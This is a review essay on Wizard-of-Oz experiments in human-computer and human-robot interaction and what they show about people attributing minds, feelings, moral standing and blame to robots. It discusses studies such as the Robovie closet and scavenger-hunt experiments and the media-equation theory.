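# What Wizard-of-Oz Studies Reveal About Human Attributions of Mind to Machines

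## How a Wizard-of-Oz study works and what it measures

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which a hidden person, called the wizard or operator, controls some or all of what a machine says or does while the participants think the machine acts by itself. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900), in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working simple machinery behind a screen. Computer engineers first used the method to try out programs they could not yet write. Robotics researchers and psychologists later adopted it, many of them to study when people credit a machine with thoughts or feelings, when they trust it or blame it, and when they object to somebody mistreating it.

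Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, filmed both sides of one such study, in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner in a food chemistry laboratory. On the participant's side, a researcher explains that three areas of the lab need cleaning and that there is no right or wrong way to give the order, except that the robot answers to "robovac". The participant hesitates for a few seconds, then tells robovac to move forward and clean. About four seconds later, a synthetic voice replies, "ok, I will clean forward now", and the robot beeps, leaves its dock and starts its motor.

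All this time a second researcher, the operator, has been sitting in the room with a laptop and a tablet, apparently to observe. Before the participant speaks to the robot, the operator has already selected the patch of floor in front of the dock, because earlier trials showed that people usually start with the nearest dirt. On hearing the order, the operator double-clicks a half-written reply, "Ok, I will clean [zone] now", types "forward" into the gap, presses enter and taps the start button on the tablet. The robot then steers itself. The operator works from a script of lines and actions that the team wrote beforehand, but the script keeps growing. It did not at first allow the verb "move", but after an earlier participant used it and the operator accepted it, the word worked for everyone.

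In another session, a participant stopped the robot and announced a new area to clean. The operator had been about to send "I will return to my base", had no line ready for this, and chose "Sorry, I don't understand your request". The team's rule for such cases was to ask "where should I clean?", and the operator sent that line a moment later, when the participant tried again. To the participant, the robot seemed to understand only the second attempt, but a person had heard both. The vacuum study was about the wording of commands, so it gives no evidence on whether anyone thought the robot had a mind. But if somebody had asked that participant how intelligent the robot was, the answer would have partly reflected how quickly the operator found the right reply.

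### From the listening typewriter to the robot laboratory

Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace the method back to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested a self-service airline ticket machine that relied on a person to link it to the booking system. In 1975 Malhotra invited people to type questions in ordinary English to what looked like a perfect question-answering system, but Malhotra wrote the answers with the help of a database. Few participants guessed this, and many were extremely impressed by the system until the debriefing, when researchers tell participants what they staged and why.

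The best-known early case is the "listening typewriter". Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, tested whether a machine that turned speech into text would be useful even if it made mistakes. People dictated letters into a microphone while a typist in an adjacent room typed their words, and the system replaced any word outside its vocabulary with a row of Xs. Depending on the version, the vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited. Some versions looked at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even on first use. Speech recognition was not yet good enough to build such a machine, so the researchers used the simulation to test its usefulness first.

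J. F. Kelley, at the same IBM research centre, named the method the "OZ paradigm". *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how Kelley developed CAL, a program that kept an appointments calendar from typed English. In the first trials CAL had no language processing, and Kelley simulated the whole system. Kelley then wrote a rough version and tested it with 15 more participants, stepping in when it failed and enlarging its dictionaries after each session. These participants knew that the experimenter would be next door, "keeping more or less of an eye on the printout", and that they could call on an intercom, but not that the experimenter could answer in the program's place or that a second terminal in that room echoed every key they pressed. After the fifteenth session Kelley stopped intervening. Six new people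 used CAL on its own, and it handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

Good, Whiteside and colleagues applied much the same procedure to electronic mail, with what they called a hidden operator. In all this work, the operator was a temporary aid for collecting the words people would use, to be removed once the software could work on its own. The researchers paid little attention to how people saw the computer. Kelley put CAL's "understanding" in quotation marks and explained in a footnote that computers do not really understand anything in the way people do.

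The operator's job grew when researchers began using the method with robots, a change that Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009) describe in *The Oz of Wizard* as largely unnoticed. Unlike a calendar program, a robot has to handle its physical surroundings as well as its user. An operator who drives it across a cluttered room is standing in for its perception and route planning as well as its movement. Steinfeld and colleagues add that reviewers accepted such studies without much suspicion.

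Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, examined how researchers ran 54 human-robot interaction experiments published between 2001 and 2011. The operator handled speech in 72.2% of them and non-verbal behaviour in 48.1%. Only 24.1% reported using the method in Kelley's way, as one stage in the repeated redesign of a system. Just 5.4% reported training the operator beforehand, and 3.7% (two studies) reported measuring the operator's mistakes.

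Riek found that 90.7% of the experiments limited the operator's output, for instance to a set of prepared lines, while only 11% limited what the operator could recognise. So the typical robot of that decade had a small repertoire, but a person with a full human understanding of the conversation chose what it said and when. The vacuum cleaner, for example, replied from a menu, but a person had to work out which pile of dirt "forward" meant.

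Some critics conclude that such studies involve only two humans interacting through a robot, not human-robot interaction. Riek recorded this criticism in 2012, and *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review of more recent work, repeats it. The strength of the criticism depends on how much the operator's own behavior affects what the participant experiences. Most of the 54 experiments give readers little way to judge this, so Riek proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer in their papers. Two of them matter a good deal for attributions of mind: whether the simulation convinced the user, and whether the operator knew the hypothesis. An operator who knows the hypothesis can bias the results toward it through the timing of the robot's responses alone.

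### How much of the operator gets through

Malhotra's set-up is at one extreme because the operator composes the answers freely, so any intelligence in them is human. This freedom lets the machine handle almost anything a participant says, but its behaviour differs slightly for each participant.

Most researchers give up some of that flexibility and have the operator pick from scripted lines, which makes sessions easier to compare and helps conceal the operator. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, whose 1993 work Pettersson and Wik describe, gave their operators a menu that assembled sentences for them, so that no spelling or grammar mistakes would reach the screen. Researchers can also program the whole performance in advance, in which case nobody chooses anything during the session and, strictly speaking, there is no operator. The machine then only seems to react, and the illusion lasts as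 long as the participant does what the researcher anticipated.

A person can also play the robot. Robins, Dautenhahn and Dubowski (2004), in *Investigating Autistic Children's Attitudes Towards Strangers with the Theatrical Robot*, hired a mime artist to perform the same five-minute routine in two outfits. One was a mask, gloves and clothes, all in the same light grey, and the other was a jacket, a colourful shirt and dark trousers. He stood still for one minute, made simple robotic movements for two and made human gestures for two more, looking straight ahead and never responding to the child. Four autistic children, aged five to ten, saw both versions about an hour apart. All four looked at him more, touched him more and stayed closer when he was dressed as a robot, and a repeat two months later gave much the same results.

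The study included only four children, and autistic children often avoid strangers, so the direction of the result may not hold for other people. The design is interesting because the person and the movements stayed the same, which leaves the costume as the most likely cause of the difference.

An even simpler design changes only a word in a story. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told people a short story in which a character named Matt pushes another, Drew, to the ground. Some heard that Drew was a boy, others a robot or a toy bear. Nobody met a machine, and a story about a robot may well affect people less than a robot in the room, but this design prevents an operator's skill from influencing the answers.

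### What researchers measure

Attribution of mind means judging that something has mental states such as thoughts, intentions or feelings. Psychologists often divide it into attributions of agency, the capacity to plan and act, and of experience, the capacity to feel states such as hunger, fear or happiness. This division follows a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which people rated more than a dozen characters, including humans of different ages, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, God and a robot. Participants rated the robot as having some agency and very little experience. According to Reinecke and colleagues, they also thought that characters with more agency deserved more blame for what they did, and that characters with more experience deserved more protection from harm.

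Those two links lead to different moral questions. Something has moral accountability if others can rightly blame it for what it does. It has moral standing if how it is treated can be right or wrong for its own sake. Under the 2007 pattern, people might blame a robot for breaking a vase but think that kicking it afterwards does the robot no wrong. Trust differs from both because it is a willingness to rely on the machine, which people can have without attributing a mind to it, as when they trust a lift.

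Researchers measure these outcomes by interviewing people, giving them rating scales or watching what they do. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) relied on interviews in a study in which an experimenter shut a protesting robot, Robovie, in a closet. Interviews let people give their reasons, but the questions can also suggest ideas to them, since few people have a settled view on robots' rights until someone asks.

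Rating scales are easier to compare. Reinecke and colleagues asked whether Drew could plan, remember, feel angry or feel afraid, and scored each answer from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). They measured the victim's moral standing by asking whether the push had hurt Drew and whether Matt should get in trouble for it. In one experiment, 156 adults gave the robot an average of 1.79 for agency and only 0.34 for experience, hardly more than the toy bear's 0.29. They thought the push had hurt the robot about as little as it hurt the bear. In an exploratory analysis, the adults' judgements about experience, but not agency, predicted their judgements about harm. That fits the 2007 pattern, and a single question such as "does the robot have a mind?" would miss a distinction that people evidently make. The 116 children in the companion experiment distinguished less sharply between agency and experience, and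 gave the robot 1.75 for experience.

To measure moral accountability, a researcher can stage a mistake that leaves the participant worse off and then ask who is to blame. Researchers can measure trust with standard questionnaires. In *SRWToolkit*, Nilgar, Van Laerhoven and Kinoti (2025) gave one to 11 people who had designed and talked to robot characters on a screen. The average score was 5.34 on a seven-point scale. Because the sample was so small and most participants were used to chatbots, this result is useful mainly as an example of how the scoring works.

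Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, though often harder to interpret. Robins and colleagues went through their videos second by second and counted gaze, touch and closeness. Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, recorded whether a tower of cans was still standing after a robot pleaded with the participant not to knock it down. To measure trust, researchers can check whether people take the machine's advice.

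These measures need not agree. Somebody can spare the tower and then tell the interviewer that robots feel nothing. Briggs and Scheutz deal with this by separating four senses in which a robot's display can be "believable". Suppose a robot kneels down and sobs:

- People may act as they would towards a more sophisticated creature that was sobbing, whatever they think is going on inside the robot. Briggs and Scheutz call this Bel1.
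- They may feel what they would feel if a living being sobbed, a pang of guilt for example (Bel2).
- They may recognise the display, that is, see that it is meant as sobbing and not as a mechanical fault (Bel3).
- They may ascribe the mental state and conclude that the robot is distressed (Bel4).

Briggs and Scheutz regard recognition as necessary for the rest but not enough to change what people do. Only ascribing distress to the robot is attribution of mind in the full sense. Acting and feeling as if it were distressed are social responses, in which people treat a machine as they would a person, whatever they believe about its mind. People's discomfort at a robot's distress therefore doesn't show that they think it suffers. Observation measures how people act, and a question about discomfort measures how they feel. Interviews and mind ratings are meant to measure what people ascribe to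 the robot, though some may just be playing along when they answer.

### Who is in control, and who people think is

Participants' beliefs about a robot's feelings are distinct from their beliefs about who is operating it. Nilsson and Siponen (2006), as described by Pettersson and Wik, treated a prototype's actual automation as independent of the automation its user perceives. Studies of perceived mind can likewise distinguish the actual controller, which produces the machine's behaviour, from the believed controller, which the participant thinks produces it. Each can be a person or a machine.

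| | Participant believes a machine is in control | Participant believes a person is in control |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is in control** | The classic Wizard-of-Oz study | A machine with an operator whom everyone knows about, such as Turvy |
| **A machine is in control** | An autonomous system presented as one, such as CAL in Kelley's last six sessions | A program that passes for a person |

In a 1993 study by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, users taught repetitive jobs to Turvy, a software assistant that they knew was played by a human operator. The operator spoke in clipped, rather mechanical sentences, and users soon played along. Pettersson and Wik report that users talked more curtly to Turvy than to the human facilitator and spoke of Turvy and the operator as two separate beings. At least in that small study, knowing about the operator didn't stop people from adjusting their manner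 to the character.

The classic study fills only the top left cell, and this limits what anyone can conclude from it. Let R(actual, believed) stand for the average response in a cell, say a rating of how much the robot can suffer. The classic study yields R(person, machine) and nothing else. To find out what difference the belief makes while a person is in control, one needs

R(person, machine) − R(person, person),

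and to find out what difference the hidden person makes while participants believe in a machine, one needs

R(person, machine) − R(machine, machine).

Measuring the effect of participants' belief about who controls the robot, or of who actually controls it, requires comparing two cells of the design. Testing whether the effect of the belief depends on who is really in control requires all four. A classic study can still show that a robot's protest matters by comparing a robot that protests with one that keeps quiet. It cannot show whether the protest would matter as much if the robot were autonomous, or if participants knew that a person was controlling it.

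Kelley's work with CAL filled two cells of the design, since participants in the last sessions followed the same procedure without a hidden operator. But Kelley was measuring how well a calendar program worked, and the program had improved since the earlier sessions.

Participants can also change cells, since anyone who guesses that there is an operator moves to the top right. Researchers therefore add a suspicion check, usually at the end, to find out whether the participant guessed. Briggs and Scheutz asked people to place their robot on a nine-point scale from "remotely controlled" to "autonomous", which allows for the likelihood that many are unsure. Actual control is also a matter of degree. A robot that steers itself while a person chooses its words belongs partly in each row, as did the vacuum cleaner.

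Results from the top left cell alone can be explained in three ways. People may believe the machine has a mind, and sympathize with, blame or trust it for that reason. They may respond socially, out of habit or because the situation invites it, without believing it has one. Or they may be responding, without knowing it, to the human understanding and timing of the operator behind the machine.

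## The view that people see a mind and moral claims in the staged robot

The simplest explanation of the results is that people mean what they say. On this view, a child who tells an interviewer that a robot was frightened believes that it was, and therefore objects to how someone treated it. Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues there and in Japan have made the fullest case for this, mainly in two Wizard-of-Oz studies from 2012. In one, children watched an adult shut a robot away despite its protests. In the other, a robot wrongly denied students a cash prize.

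### Robovie and the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues tested 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels with two arms, a moving head and camera eyes. Robovie could run autonomously, but in this study an operator controlled it over a wireless network. This allowed behaviour beyond the robot's own abilities and kept the sessions nearly identical.

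The script built a relationship in small steps. Robovie greeted the child by name, shook hands and explained some of the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from, and the experimenter conceded that Robovie was right. On the way to a map, it talked about its interest in the sea and asked the child to move a ball out of its path. The experimenter then left the two alone, supposedly to fetch a clipboard. After an awkward silence, Robovie complimented the child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange, and apologised for not seeing colours well. They played the guessing game I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug.

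In the next round it was Robovie's turn to guess. A second experimenter walked in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. "You're just a robot," the experimenter answered. "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared, that the closet was dark and that it would be all by itself.

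Until then nearly all the children had treated Robovie much as they might treat a new acquaintance. Of the 90, 97% shook its hand, 94% hugged it, and 38% started an exchange that the script had not invited, such as by asking what it liked to do. When Robovie got the colour of their shoes wrong, 58% let the mistake pass, and many of them later explained that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. During the closet scene, however, the researchers recorded a spoken response from at most 4%, though 58% looked across at the first experimenter. The evidence of moral concern therefore comes almost entirely from what the children said afterwards. Their silence during the scene doesn't show indifference, though, because children in a laboratory with two adults have good reason to keep quiet.

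The first experimenter then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. Most said Robovie was intelligent (79%), could be sad (64%) and had feelings (60%). Most also said it could be their friend (77%) and that they would trust it with a secret (57%). Just over half (54%) said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom.

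An answer of "not all right" need not be a moral judgement about the robot. Kahn and several of the same colleagues had run into this problem in earlier work on AIBO, a robot dog, in which 76% of children gave answers that counted as granting it moral standing. Some of the questions asked whether it was OK to throw AIBO away or destroy it, and a child might well object to destroying an expensive computer simply because it is a waste. For Robovie, the researchers therefore used a stricter test from developmental psychology, which a child passed only by meeting three conditions:

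- The child said that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right.
- The child still said so about a distant country where people do this to robots all the time.
- The child gave a moral reason, such as unfairness or harm to Robovie.

On this test, 31% of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie, compared with 74% about a person. The 31% is more substantial than it first appears, because a quarter of the children did not meet the test even for a human victim. But the stricter test lowers the figure for a person by about a quarter and the figure for Robovie by more than two fifths. The children's objections on behalf of the robot were less firm, or harder for them to justify.

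Their concern for Robovie also had limits. Only 14% denied that a person could own it, and only 11% denied that a person could sell it. A third thought it should have the right to vote, and 42% thought it should be paid for teaching all day. These answers are consistent with believing that Robovie has feelings. People buy and sell dogs without doubting that dogs can be frightened, and adults in the later blame study made the same comparison.

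A more puzzling result came from a story in which aliens arrive on an Earth that has robots but no people. 63% of the children said that it would not be all right for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% objected to the aliens crushing it for recycling. Kahn and colleagues designed the story to exclude human interests, so they take these answers as evidence that children value the robot for its own sake. They may be right, but the story also replaces a human owner with an invader. Children who think it is all right for people to sell Robovie might object to aliens doing so because the aliens have no claim to it.

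### What changes at fifteen

The oldest children credited Robovie with less of almost everything, as a selection of the answers shows.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
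| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Aliens should not crush Robovie | 87% | 93% | 57% | 79% |

The researchers combined the answers into three scales measuring how far each child saw Robovie as a mental, a social and a moral being. The 15-year-olds scored significantly lower than the younger children on all three. The gap was widest on the moral scale, where they averaged 5.60 out of 14, compared with 8.59 for the two younger groups combined. The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly from each other.

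Kahn and colleagues warn against concluding that children simply grow out of a mistake, because more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That fairly describes their answers overall, but on the two questions that matter most here, only 43% said that Robovie had feelings and only 37% objected to putting it in the closet. The study included no adults, so it could not show whether scepticism peaks in adolescence or keeps growing into adulthood.

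More than half of the 9-year-olds would let Robovie vote in a presidential election, so some of their other affirmative answers may reflect goodwill towards a robot they had just hugged rather than a considered view of what it is.

Individual children differed at least as much as the age groups did. When the researchers grouped children with similar answers, 29 gave Robovie high scores for mind, friendship and morality, and 28 gave it high scores for mind and friendship but only moderate ones for morality. Another 25, including 14 of the thirty 15-year-olds, gave it moderate to low scores on all three. The last eight gave it high scores for morality but moderate to low scores for mind and friendship. Eight children out of 90 are not many, but their answers suggest that some people object to mistreating a robot for reasons other than seeing a mind in it.

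### Blaming a robot for a lost prize

The second study tested whether people also hold a robot responsible. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates spent 15 minutes with Robovie, which an operator again controlled. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) later published the script in *Coding Manual for the Study*. Robovie showed the student some bonsai trees, corrected the experimenter about where they came from and made a weak joke about wishing it had feet. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt. A student who spotted at least seven of the 20 items on a card within two minutes would win $20.

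The researchers had made the game easy enough that every student found seven items, but Robovie announced that the student had found only five. The operator had a reply ready for most objections. If a student insisted on seven, Robovie said, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." If a student held up the card with the items crossed off, it replied that the student must be mistaken. A second experimenter ended the argument when it was settled or going in circles, the student raised their voice in anger, or ten seconds passed in silence. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most students argued with Robovie and some accused it of lying or cheating.

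In the interview that followed, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. The students also rated how responsible and accountable Robovie was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely), and did the same for a person who had caused the same harm and for a vending machine that had failed to give change. They rated Robovie significantly less accountable than the person and significantly more accountable than the vending machine.

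Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that about three-quarters of the students believed Robovie could think and half called it conscious, but only about 30% credited it with emotions. This resembles the 2007 study of mind perception, in which people tied blame to agency. An accusation of lying fits too, since a liar has to know the truth and intend to hide it. The students therefore seem to have blamed Robovie as something they thought could make decisions.

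Some students who held Robovie responsible may have been repeating what the robot had told them about its role. The operator's script had it tell students who kept objecting, "I am responsible for making this judgment," and tell those who asked for the experimenter that there was no need, because the decision was its own. A few minutes later, an interviewer asked the same students how responsible Robovie was. One student cited its role: "He's accountable because that's his job." People can hold a referee accountable for a bad call because of the referee's position, and a student could judge a robot scorekeeper the same way without deciding whether it had a mind.

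The comparison with the vending machine is also uneven. The students had just lost $20 after a failed argument with Robovie, whereas they only imagined the machine, which silently kept their change. A fairer comparison would be a scoreboard that displayed the wrong total, or a robot that announced the score in one sentence without arguing. Researchers can also study blame without staging an encounter. In an experiment with 513 people, the philosopher Markus Kneer described an agent that knowingly risks causing substantial harm, and varied whether the agent was a human, a group or an AI system. This design keeps the offence the same for every agent, but the participants lose nothing themselves.

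### Between living and not living

Kahn and colleagues think these in-between ratings reflect how people classify robots. Kahn, Reichert and colleagues (2011) suggested in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* that robots with human-like personalities may form a new ontological category, a new basic kind of thing alongside people, animals and artefacts. When the interviewer in the closet study asked children whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose, saying in various ways that it was in between or fitted neither description. One explained, "He's like, he's half living, half not."

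Kahn and colleagues compare this to showing someone an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. The person understands the question and can see some truth in both answers, but neither is right, because mixing red and yellow makes a different colour with its own name. They propose that robots are "technologically alive", meaning that they act on their own, learn and communicate but are not biological. That would explain how a child can think that Robovie has feelings and can be a friend, but also that a person may own it. The researchers call the idea "highly speculative".

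It fits many of the answers, but the evidence for it is thin. Somebody who says "in between" may mean a third category or may be unable to decide between the usual two. In the blame study, the interviewer first asked how Robovie was like a living being, then how it was like a technology, and then whether it was a living being, a technology "or something in-between". After listing points on both sides, a student could easily choose "in-between" as a compromise. According to Ackerman, the students split evenly between "technology" and "in-between".

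One way to tell a new category from indecision is to check whether people agree about what belongs in it. People who share the category "bird" can predict a good deal about an unfamiliar bird. The children in the closet study agreed much less and fell into four groups with quite different views of Robovie's mind and moral claims. A shared category may form as children grow up around such machines, which is closer to what the researchers predict, but a single meeting with one robot can't show that.

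Robots may not be special in this respect either. *Extraordinary entities*, a paper on what lay people's beliefs about robots reveal about how they sort the world, accepts that robots defy ordinary categories. But plants, germs and spirits are also hard to classify as animate or inanimate, and people dealt with all of them long before robots existed. If people have always coped with such cases, we don't need a new category to explain why someone would call a robot "half living, half not".

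### The same words from a robot and a laptop

If people respond to a mind they see in the robot, anything that makes a mind easier to see should strengthen the response, even when the machine says the same things. Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017), in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*, tested this by giving the same script to Nao, a small humanoid robot that stood on the table, and to a laptop with a monitor showing a face modelled on Nao's. An operator in another room chose each machine's responses from a list.

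Participants came in groups of three or four, joined by a confederate, a member of the research team who posed as another participant. Each group imagined surviving a shipwreck and had to choose five of ten items to take on the lifeboat. The confederate, supposedly picked at random, read out the answers for the machine to record. The machine always recorded the third and fifth answers incorrectly. It apologised the first time by saying it was still learning, and the second time by saying it knew it had already made a mistake. The confederate stayed neutral with half of the groups. With the other half, he rolled his eyes, spoke slowly in a condescending tone and made remarks such as "This robot is stupid".

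The analysis covered 80 people, 20 in each combination of machine and manner. Participants perceived mistreatment of the robot but not of the computer. They also felt significantly more sympathy for the robot and thought it much more capable of emotion. The operator's part was nearly identical in both versions, so the operator's wit or timing is unlikely to explain these differences. The study is a valuable addition to Kahn's two studies, which did not vary the machine that participants met.

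The study cannot separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of its gestures. Nao waved when it was ready for an answer, and when it apologised it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears. The laptop had a face but no arms, so it could do neither. Participants who called the robot more emotional may have been accurately reporting that they had seen it cry and had not seen the computer do so. They were also much less familiar with the robot than with the computer (2.53 against 4.95 on a seven-point scale), and novelty could have made them watch it more closely. Because people took part in groups and saw the same incident together, the 20 participants made up only about six separate sessions.

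The comparison with a laptop shows that a body with expressive gestures shifts people's judgements towards a mind, as the first view predicts. But people can rate a robot as more capable of emotion than a laptop without rating it as very capable, so the comparison doesn't show that they came to believe it had a mind.

### What the robot had already told them

A more serious gap in the closet study is that every child heard Robovie protest. No group of children saw it go into the closet silently or heard it say that it didn't mind, so nobody can tell how much of the 54% was due to the protest and how much to the robot's appearance or the 15 minutes of friendly conversation. The comparison with a broom does not help, because a broom differs from Robovie in all these respects.

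Robovie's protest also gave the children answers to several of the interview questions. Robovie said its feelings were hurt before the interviewer asked whether it had feelings. It said stopping the game was unfair before the interviewer asked whether the children agreed, and 88% did. Kahn and colleagues' example of a moral reason is that the closet was wrong because Robovie "said he was scared". The children's reasons may show the same influence. They cited fairness in 35% of their justifications for not putting Robovie in the closet, but in only 10% of those about a person, who in the imagined case had said nothing about fairness. The script also gave the children grounds to trust Robovie's word by letting it win the argument about the coral.

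An online experiment suggests that the protest mattered a good deal. In *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm artificial entities whose descriptions varied at random on 11 features. All 11 affected the participants' answers, but the capacities to express emotion and make moral judgements had the largest effects. Robovie displayed both within about a minute, when it said that it was scared and called its treatment unfair. A human-like body had a smaller effect. These participants only read descriptions, but if the same ranking holds face to face, a silent Robovie would have won much less support.

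This weakens the first view less than it might seem to. People usually learn that somebody is frightened because that person says so, and a child who believes Robovie when it says it is scared has attributed fear to it as much as a child who worked it out alone. The children also didn't accept everything they heard. The experimenter had contradicted Robovie, telling them that it was only a robot and didn't care, and 40% did not affirm that it had feelings even after hearing it say so. Without a control group, however, the study can't show what caused the attribution. It would matter a great deal to a robot designer, for example, whether one line of dialogue is enough to double the number of children who think the robot can suffer.

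Another doubt is whether the children believed what they were saying. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that people treat robots like characters in a play, becoming absorbed in the characters' troubles without confusing the performance with real life. Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether children behave towards a robot "as" or only "as if". Kahn and colleagues give three reasons to think that the children in their study were not pretending. The children largely kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain. Their behaviour was consistent with their stated reasons. Finally, in a separate study, Severson had asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. They admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo.

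The first two reasons are weak, since children can keep up a game for an hour and a child who is playing along will also act the part. Severson's result is much better evidence because the study tested for pretence and found it where one would expect to. However, it involved a different robot and mostly younger children, and attributions to Robovie fell at age 15. Kahn and colleagues concede that somebody could talk for years as if a robot mattered morally without believing it, just as a minister with private doubts can go on preaching. Most of the children did at least take Robovie for an autonomous machine, since 81% rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it.

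### Stories in which no robot protests

The experiments by Reinecke and colleagues avoid several of these problems because there was no operator, the robot didn't speak, and participants didn't spend 15 minutes befriending it. Most participants judged two stories, one in which Matt pushes Drew and one in which he insults Drew. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Three of the four experiments were with children, 415 in total, and the fourth was with adults.

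In the first experiment, children aged 4 to 13 rated the robot's agency about as high as a human boy's (2.19 and 2.26 on the 0-to-3 scale) and far above the toy bear's (0.90). They thought Matt's behaviour had hurt the robot nearly as much as the boy, and that he deserved about the same punishment in both cases. So children will credit a robot with a mind and object to its mistreatment even if it has never claimed to have feelings. This answers part of the complaint about Robovie's protest, which may have strengthened an existing tendency but is unlikely to have created it.

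The second group, 148 children aged 5 to 10, judged all three characters, and the researchers asked them whether it was okay to push Drew. This question measures moral standing better than asking whether Drew was hurt, since one can notice harm without minding it. With age, children became more tolerant of pushing the robot relative to pushing the boy. They also credited the robot with less agency and less capacity for hunger and fear, and the second decline was steeper. Children who attributed more feeling to a character were less willing to say that pushing it was okay, and this link was stronger than the link with agency (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13).

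This connection is the most useful finding for the first view. If people care about a robot because they think it can feel, then concern should fade as the belief fades, and over these years it did. The closet study showed a similar joint decline, but at a later age. Its 9- and 12-year-olds hardly differed, and the drop came by 15. Perhaps a robot that talks and asks for a hug sustains the belief longer than a picture in a story does, but the two studies used different questions and age ranges, so the comparison can only suggest this. Shen later took up the same question with a robot that families could buy, in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*.

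In the last experiment, children had to give up something of their own to show concern. Each of 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, received four tokens to exchange for a prize, and could give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Children who attributed more mental life to a character gave it more, and older children gave the robot less relative to the boy. But overall, children did not give the robot significantly less than the boy or significantly more than the bear. Only the rock received significantly less than the boy and the robot, though some children gave it tokens too.

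Reinecke and colleagues added the tokens partly to rule out pretending, but they acknowledge that the children may still have been pretending, since they gave tokens even to a rock. An experimenter was watching, which may also have made the children more generous. The first experiment shows signs of the same problem. When the researchers counted only whether a child answered yes or no, and ignored how much harm the child saw, the answers about harm did not differ between the boy, the robot and the bear. A child who was playing along, or who tended to say yes, would credit every character with feelings and object to every push. That could produce some of the link between mind and moral concern without any firm belief about robots. Reinecke and colleagues still consider it possible that the younger children really believed the robot had a mind.

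Adults' responses are harder to explain on this view. Those who heard the story thought Matt had hurt the robot no more than the bear (0.76 and 0.86 out of 3, against 2.27 for the boy), yet they wanted him punished more for attacking the robot than for attacking the bear. They may have been thinking of the damage to an expensive machine, or of what kind of person would attack it. Students who had met Robovie were more willing to attribute a mind to it, but most still did not think it had emotions. Adults may blame a robot because they believe it can make decisions, but it is much less clear that they feel sorry for one because they believe it suffers.

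## The view that people respond socially without believing in a mind

People can be polite or even kind to a machine without thinking it has a mind. Someone who says "sorry" after bumping into a shop dummy has not concluded that the dummy felt anything. Many researchers explain people's reactions to robots the same way, arguing that participants comfort a robot, argue with it or spare it because the situation invites that behaviour.

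Researchers who hold this view disagree about how the situation prompts social responses. Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that social cues automatically trigger social habits before people consider what the machine is. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people knowingly play along with a character, much as they would with a puppet.

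### Habits that social cues set off

Reeves and Nass called their theory the media equation because they held that people respond to media as they respond to real life. Researchers also call it "computers are social actors", or CASA. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, retraces the argument. For thousands of years living creatures, mostly other people, were the only source of rich social behaviour, so humans evolved fast, automatic reactions to it. Computers that praise people or answer them have existed for only a few decades, far too short a time for the brain to evolve a separate reaction. A compliment from a computer therefore sets off the reaction that evolved for compliments from people. Reeves and Nass thought this was true of everyone, whatever their age or experience with computers.

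Nass and Moon later explained why people respond socially to computers even when they know what a computer is. As Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) summarise the idea in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, a few cues are enough to prompt this response, such as language, interactivity or a job that people usually do. These cues draw attention to the machine's social side and away from the fact that it cannot think or feel. Someone can therefore be polite to a computer and still sincerely deny that it has feelings.

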